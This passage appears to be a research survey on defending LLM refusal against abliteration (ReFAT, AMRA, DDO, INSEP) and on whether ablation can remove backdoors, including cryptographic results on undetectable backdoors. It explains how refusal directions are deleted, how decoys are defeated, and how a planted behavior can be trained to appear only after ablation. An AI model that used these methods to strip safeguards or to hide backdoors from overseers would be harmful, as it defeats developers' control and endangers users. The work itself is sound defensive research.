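In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to delete because most refusals are short and formulaic. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary exchanges, hoping to spread the refusal signal over more directions.

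After ablation, the retrained models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful requests, while the original models refused 13.6% to 20.7%. The researchers computed new directions on the retrained models and chose the one that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of responses coherent.

Ablation also did more damage to the retrained models. The retrained Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the original model's fell by less than a point. This is some evidence that retraining had entangled refusal with other abilities. A backdoor entangled in the same way would be hard to remove without harming those abilities too.

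It's less clear that the signal had spread. The longer responses begin with a harmless overview, so activations at the end of the prompt may mostly reflect that opening rather than the refusal that follows. A direction from the response tokens might have worked better, as in Kim and colleagues' backdoor tests. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only one kind of ablation, with directions from the prompt. Their judge also classified responses as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted a harmless overview with no refusal as a success.

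### Training with the direction removed

A more direct approach is to rehearse the ablation during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced a method called ReFAT that does this:

1. Every four training steps, compute the difference in means between 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.
2. On a random share of training passes, remove that difference from the activations of harmful prompts at every layer.
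3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts whether or not the difference is there, and to answer harmless prompts normally.

Recomputing the direction matters because training changes the model and could otherwise move its refusal signal to a new direction. The table shows the harmful-response rate after ablation, including for a control trained on the same examples with no direction removed during training.

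| Model | No added training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The control separates the effect of applying the ablation during training from the effect of training on more refusals. On Llama-3-8B, almost all of the improvement came from applying the ablation. This method is essentially the training proposed earlier for a backdoor attacker, with refusal in place of the planted behavior.

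Later tests were less favorable. Muhamed and colleagues tested a released Llama-3-8B model trained with ReFAT and found a harmful-response rate of 4.4% after standard ablation. They then used Heretic, a public tool that automatically tries many combinations of directions, layers and strengths. Its best result in 200 trials was 85.3%, close to the 88.7% it achieved on the unprotected model. Training had apparently made the model robust to the version of ablation used in training, but not to others. ReFAT also did worse on some other models, even against standard ablation. For example, the rate was 57.6% when Muhamed and colleagues applied ReFAT to a newer version of Mistral-7B.

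### Aliases and decoys

The developer can also change what the user measures. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that layers write a random "alias" in place of the refusal signal. For one refusal direction r of length 1 and an alias a, the method (AMRA) replaces each chosen matrix W with

W′ = W + (a − r)rᵀW.

If W would have written 3r, the edited matrix writes 3r + 3(a − r) = 3a. Later layers wouldn't process the alias the way they process r, so AMRA also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream to keep their outputs as close as possible to the originals.

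On Gemma-2-9B, AMRA raised the refusal score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3 (higher means more refusal). The score was about 7 before ablation, so ablation still removed much of the refusal. The share of grade-school math problems the model solved also fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Llama-3-8B lost little math performance, but its refusal score after ablation rose only slightly, from 5.7 to 7.8.

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a much larger false one. Their method, DDO, overwrites a few little-used MLP neurons. Each neuron reads a, the component of its input along the refusal direction, and writes

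s·βa²σ(βa)·u.

Here u is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, s and β are positive constants, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Harmful prompts tend to have a large positive a, so they move far along u, while harmless prompts move little.

This can protect refusal. Suppose an early layer writes 10 along u for harmful prompts, and a later layer writes the refusal signal, 1 along r. In coordinates (r, u), the difference in means after the later layer is (1, 10), which is nearly all decoy. The user ablates this direction at every layer, so the early decoy is already gone when the later layer writes (1, 0). Ablating the direction from (1, 0) leaves about (0.99, −0.10), which keeps 99% of the refusal signal.

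The order matters because if both signals were in the activation together, the same deletion would remove both. This fits Muhamed and colleagues' finding that, in models where refusal depends on a particular group of layers, the decoys need to come before those layers.

In the example, a user can also defeat the decoy by measuring again with the first ablation in place. The second measurement gives (0.99, −0.10), which is nearly pure refusal.

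On Llama-3-8B, DDO reduced the harmful-response rate after standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and Heretic's best result from 88.7% to 18%. Random decoys only reduced the standard rate to 72.3%. DDO optimizes its decoys by repeatedly recomputing the difference in means, ablating it, and penalizing any change this causes in the model's output. Muhamed and colleagues then let the user measure and ablate up to eight times, with each ablation added to the earlier ones. The highest harmful-response rate rose to 65% for a version of DDO with several groups of decoys, 60% for ReFAT, and 58% for the best of the methods they tested this way.

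A user can also delete several directions at once. With one group of decoys, DDO held the rate to 4% when the user deleted one direction, but the rate rose to 39% when the user deleted sixteen. Adding more groups helped against deletions of many directions but weakened the protection against a single deletion, raising the rate from 10% with one group to 27% with four. If the total strength is fixed, each of k equally strong decoys has only 1/√k of the strength of a single decoy. A backdoor scattered over k directions avoids this problem if each input uses just one of them at full strength, as in the earlier example where 1 − 1/k of the signal survived.

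### Making the two groups overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the user's estimate depends on. Let r̂ be the difference-in-means direction with length 1, and let p = h·r̂ be an activation's component along it. At each layer, their measure of separability is

d = (mean p for harmful prompts − mean p for harmless prompts)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless).

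If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 4.2 and 4.0 and raises both variances to 2, d falls to 0.04/4 = 0.01. Shrinking all the activations proportionally wouldn't lower d, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

INSEP recomputes r̂ for every training batch. It also selects the 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts that are easiest to separate, out of 128 of each, so that training concentrates on the hardest cases.

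A model could make d small by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which would destroy refusal. The full loss therefore includes three behavioral terms:

λ_d·d/d₀ + λ_r·R + λ_c·C + λ_p·P,

where d₀ is the separability before training and the λs are weights. R penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and C does the same for the original answers to harmless prompts. P trains the model to refuse even when its response already begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A backdoor attacker could adapt R to preserve the planted behavior on triggered inputs and C to preserve normal behavior on clean ones.

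Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other methods on eight models. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harm scores come from a classifier and run from 0 to 1.

| Protection | Harm after difference-in-means ablation | Harm after Heretic | Coherent responses | Responses that address the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
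| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.048 | 53.8% | 52.7% |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 100% | 99.5% |

AMRA had the lowest harm scores, but nearly half of its responses were incoherent or failed to address the question. The classifier counts gibberish as safe, which lowers the harm score. Incoherence doesn't explain the whole result, though. The best AMRA configuration from a search over 100 had a harm score of 0.005 after difference-in-means ablation, and 88% of its responses were coherent. This result comes from a single training run.

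Averaged over the eight models, INSEP reduced harm from 0.455 to 0.080 after difference-in-means ablation and from 0.820 to 0.081 after Heretic. These reductions don't come from degraded answers. The separability term accounts for much of the effect. Without it, harm on Qwen2.5-7B after difference-in-means ablation was 0.381. Without C, harm was 0.030, but 41% of responses were incoherent.

INSEP left harmful and harmless prompts distinguishable. On Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced the AUROC along the difference-in-means direction from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. But a different direction, chosen to account for how much the activations vary, still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. Ablating this second direction gave a harm score of 0.395 on the unprotected model and only 0.036 on the protected one. A backdoor trained the same way might survive ablation and still be easy for a monitor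 to detect.

### How strong is the evidence for INSEP?

Brugere and colleagues computed new directions on the protected models, but only from averages or related statistics. They acknowledge that they did not test a user who runs an optimization on the protected model to find the direction whose deletion best removes refusal. They also did not run the repeated ablation that weakened DDO and ReFAT.

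INSEP normally protects only the last token of the prompt, and a slightly broader search by the user weakened the protection somewhat. When the user could choose among the last five tokens as well as the layers, the worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the unprotected model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the worst score to 0.133.

The record of earlier methods is another reason for caution. Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert the activations that lead to harmful output. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests of this method, the harmful-response rate after standard ablation was 0% on Yi-1.5-9B but 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. Using a score that combined harm and response quality, Brugere and colleagues found that each of the six methods they compared with INSEP did worse than no protection on at least one model. INSEP did better than no protection on all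 eight models, but no other group has yet published a test of it.

### A planted behavior that depends on ablation

In an experiment closer to a backdoor, Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker string in response to certain prompts. Some copies learned the marker while a simulated ablation removed the refusal direction, and others learned it without the ablation. In both cases, additional loss terms preserved refusal and normal behavior in the unedited model.

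With ordinary training, the marker appeared in 78.31% of responses before ablation and 0.14% afterward. When training simulated the ablation, the marker appeared in 0.55% before and 99.98% afterward. So an attacker who anticipates an edit can train a behavior that rarely appears until the edit is made. A defender who ablates one backdoor might activate another, which would be hard to notice if the defender didn't know the second one's trigger.

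This doesn't quite test whether a backdoor can survive removal, because the ablated direction was the one for refusal, and nobody tried to find and delete a direction for the marker. The marker also worked in only one state of the model, whereas a backdoor attacker would usually want the behavior both before and after the edit. ReFAT trained refusal to work in both states, so doing the same for a planted behavior seems feasible, but nobody has done it.

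### Where backdoors differ from refusal

An attacker who controls training has more freedom than most developers have used to protect refusal. AMRA and DDO edit finished models, and ReFAT and INSEP fine-tune them with small sets of added weights. The attacker can simulate ablation from the start of training.

Refusal has to cover many kinds of requests in almost any wording, while a backdoor may have to respond to only one phrase. This narrowness helps the attacker, who can simulate ablation during training on almost exactly the inputs that will matter. It may also help the defender, because refusal's breadth may make it harder to delete. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and several components of refusal remained after ablation. An ordinary backdoor is less likely to develop such redundancy,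 so the attacker would have to add it through training.

The defender also usually has no reason to keep anything like the planted behavior, so they can delete several directions as long as the model stays useful. The attacker can limit this freedom by planting a behavior that resembles a valuable one, as with Kim and colleagues' targeted-refusal backdoors.

An attacker can also accept a lower success rate than a developer can. After repeated ablation of DDO, the model still gave no harmful answer to at least 35% of harmful requests. That is a poor result for a developer, but a backdoor that worked on 35% of triggered inputs could be very useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

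A defender who knows the trigger has much better data than a user trying to remove refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways, including subject and wording, so their difference in means mixes several things. The defender can isolate the trigger's effect by comparing the same prompt with and without it. INSEP makes two groups overlap along their average difference, which could still leave large differences between paired prompts, pointing in various directions. The defender could look for the main axes of those differences, so hiding a backdoor from such pairs is probably harder than hiding refusal from two lists of unrelated prompts.

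Being able to retrain the model also helps this defender. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without protection, and none of the other six methods did much better. Brugere and colleagues treat such fine-tuning as a separate threat, but for a backdoor defender, fine-tuning is another way to repair the model. The defender would train it on triggered prompts paired with normal answers. As with Kim and colleagues' API-key backdoors, this can fail when the examples don't cover the situation in which the backdoor appears.

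A clean copy of the model would also help the defender. Truong and Russinovich both note that their protections are useless if the unprotected weights are public, because a user can edit those instead. Similarly, if an attacker fine-tuned a public model, the defender may be able to go back to the original model or compare the two sets of weights.

These advantages shrink considerably if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Someone removing refusal knows what they are looking for and can download lists of harmful prompts. Without the trigger, a backdoor defender can't form the pairs, write the right training examples or measure whether an edit worked.

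A poison-only attacker cannot use most of these methods, because ReFAT, DDO and INSEP require access to the model's activations during training or optimization, and AMRA requires editing the finished weights. The exception is training on longer refusals, which changes only the training examples. An attacker could imitate this by writing long, varied planted responses, but nobody appears to have tested whether doing so protects a backdoor from ablation.

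## Does theory say that a hidden backdoor cannot be removed?

Theory does not rule out removing a hidden backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors so well that no feasible test will find them, but a defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. With enough clean data and computing power, a defender can always replace the suspect model by training a new one. Faster repairs that avoid full retraining provably work for certain simple kinds of task, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast repair works on every possible model.

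### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave precise definitions. Honest training produces a classifier h. The attacker's training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, which lets the attacker change any input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T satisfies

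|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]| ≈ 0,

where an output of 1 means "backdoored". A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a test may raise alarms, but it raises them about equally often for honest and backdoored models.

Under black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and see the answers. White-box undetectability is stronger because the test also has the model's weights. The test doesn't have the secret key in either case, so these definitions don't describe the defenders in the ablation studies, who know the trigger and can add it to an input.

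### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors exist in three settings:

| Models covered | What the defender can examine | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
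| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | It is hard to detect slightly greater spread in random data along a hidden direction with few nonzero entries (sparse PCA) |

The backdoor for arbitrary classifiers uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, and a valid signature in the input triggers the backdoor. A defender who only submits queries has practically no chance of finding a valid signature.

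The checker is in the weights, however, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone inspecting the weights could easily discover it. A defender who found it could remove it or use it to recognize every triggered input. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help the defender make new ones, because each needs its own signature, but removing the checker doesn't require new ones.

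In the other two settings, the hidden layer's weights are random and training fits only the output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't feasibly tell the resulting network from an honest one. But in the cosine network, the trigger adds the same vector k to every input, so a defender who has one clean input and its triggered version can subtract the first from the second to find k.

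The defender could then apply directional ablation to the input. If r is k scaled to length 1,

(x + k) − r(r·(x + k)) = x − r(r·x),

so the network receives the same input with or without the trigger. The edit also changes clean inputs, and the defender might have to refit the output layer to recover accuracy. Even so, this backdoor is provably undetectable to someone without the trigger and has a simple remedy for someone with it.

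Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning can't remove a backdoor from such a network. But the defender would notice that training had no effect, and could train a new network to copy the old one's outputs on ordinary inputs. Those inputs contain no valid signatures, so the new network would have no examples of a signature backdoor to learn from.

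### Extensions to larger networks

The white-box theorems cover networks far simpler than those in use, and the researchers called their result a proof of concept. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the cosine construction in working code, but only for the same class of models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to much more general networks, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models (scramble the computation without changing its results), which ordinary developers don't do.

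In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They alter the fully connected layers at the end of the network and add random noise to hide the change. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Their proof, which relies on sparse PCA, compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce this noisy model.

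Fine-tuning weakened these backdoors inconsistently. Ablation might work better if the defender knew the trigger, because the planted weights in each layer respond to activations along a single hidden direction. Deleting that direction would remove their input signal, but the defender would first have to estimate the direction accurately.

Eggen and colleagues' attack would probably be harder to ablate. It strengthens a direction that the classifier already uses to tell the original class from the target class, so deleting that direction could also make the classifier worse at distinguishing them. The backdoor survived pruning, weight clipping and added weight noise, unless the defense was strong enough to make the model unusable. These tests used ResNet and vision transformer models, for which the researchers conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but don't prove it.

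Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks. The honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The proof requires the first layer to be random and frozen, and the later layers to roughly preserve distances. The backdoor lets the attacker find two distinct inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which is different from forcing it to give a chosen answer.

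They also report a weakness in the 2022 cosine construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's trigger, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognize a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

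1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can sample inputs labeled by it. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win with high probability.

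The random trigger is essential. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, the original function could have an oddity at x* and the "backdoored" function an equivalent oddity elsewhere, so the defender couldn't tell which was the original. Real attackers can choose their triggers, so a defense that wins this game may not work against them.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

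max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. This quantity also determines how many examples a learner needs. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in d.

The defender can win by learning a replacement function from small samples. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor changed. The defender labels the sample with the suspect function, learns a new function from it, and uses the new function to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the majority answer differs from the suspect function's. The majority answer is probably what the original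 function would have given, so the defender can also use it to repair the output.

This general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. They also construct classes that are easy to defend but hard to learn.

Decision trees are a more natural example of a shortcut. When inputs are uniformly random bit strings, only about one in a million reaches a given leaf 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually has to use such a leaf, so the defender can flag any input that ends unusually deep in the tree. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

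Looking for unusual internal behavior doesn't always work, though. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. Every combination of values arriving at any single gate also occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a monitor that checked each gate separately would detect nothing rare when the trigger appeared. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor.

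No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does a strong form of obfuscation that can hide an exception for one input inside a circuit.

This result also limits removal. Suppose a fast repair could restore the original answer on the trigger of any such circuit while leaving ordinary answers alone. The defender could then run the circuit before and after the repair and raise an alarm whenever the answers differed. The theorem rules out such an efficient detector, so no such universal repair exists if the assumptions hold. But a defender who already knows the trigger only has to reverse the circuit's answer on that one input.

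### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) aim to remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They avoid the limit on universal repairs by assuming that the correct answers follow a simple pattern that the attacker does not control. The attacker can choose any sufficiently accurate model and the input on which to exploit it.

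Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input. To find the answer for a suspicious input x*, the defender does the following:

1. Choose two random points on a straight line through x*.
2. Ask the model for its answers at those points.
3. Extend the line through the two answers to x*.
4. Repeat with other lines and take the median.

If the points are 2 and 3 units from x* in the same direction and the model's answers are 14 and 16, the answer at x* should be 10. The defender never uses the model's answer for x*. The method samples each point so that, taken alone, it looks like a random input. An attacker couldn't corrupt many of the answers to such inputs without making the model inaccurate, which ordinary testing would reveal.

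Extending the line magnifies small errors, so the proof requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept at x*, where n is the number of input features. For 100 features, that is 2,000 times smaller. A similar method works for polynomials of degree D, but the factor grows roughly as (nD²)^D. For 100 features and degree 2, the factor is about 160,000, ignoring constants.

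These methods repair one answer at a time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to produce an entire clean model when the inputs are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s and the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of input bits. In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero weight has size at least τ. An accurate model must have large weights on the same products as this function, whatever the attacker did to the model. The defender queries the model to find those products, then estimates their weights from clean labeled data.

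The class includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits. For the rule "both of these bits are +1", τ is 1/2, and the proof requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², or about 0.17%.

In both cases, the repair succeeds if its result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender doesn't need the trigger, and knowing it wouldn't strengthen the guarantee. When the correct answers have no pattern, however, repairing a model by querying it provably takes no less work than learning from scratch.

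The 2022 paper's simpler repair is to average the model's answers over random points near the input. This works if the correct answers vary smoothly and the trigger changes the input by much less than the added noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can use a larger trigger or corrupt the answers at all the nearby points.

All these repairs treat the model as a black box, so they are not evidence that deleting a direction works. They also cover tasks much simpler than writing text. But they do prove that some undetectable backdoors can be removed.

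### Could ordinary training produce such a backdoor?

The undetectable backdoors above come from tampering with random numbers or writing the mechanism into the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't get the same protection by poisoning labels. If training on labeled examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to learn the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning labels.

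Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance level when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The theorem allows the attacker to run the training, so it seems to cover concealment penalties like Tan and Shokri's, provided that the trigger rule enters only through labeled examples. It doesn't cover attacks such as Adap-Blend, whose training triggers differ from the ones used later. It also assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs. Recovering the rule doesn't by itself remove the backdoor, though a defender could use the rule to block triggered inputs or to gather more of them for estimating directions to ablate.

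An attacker who edits a language model's weights directly has more options. Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, so that no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor. The construction doesn't make the altered model indistinguishable from a clean one.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated informally, meaning that its computation is too tangled for anyone to follow. None of these theorems establishes how hard it is to remove a backdoor from such a network.
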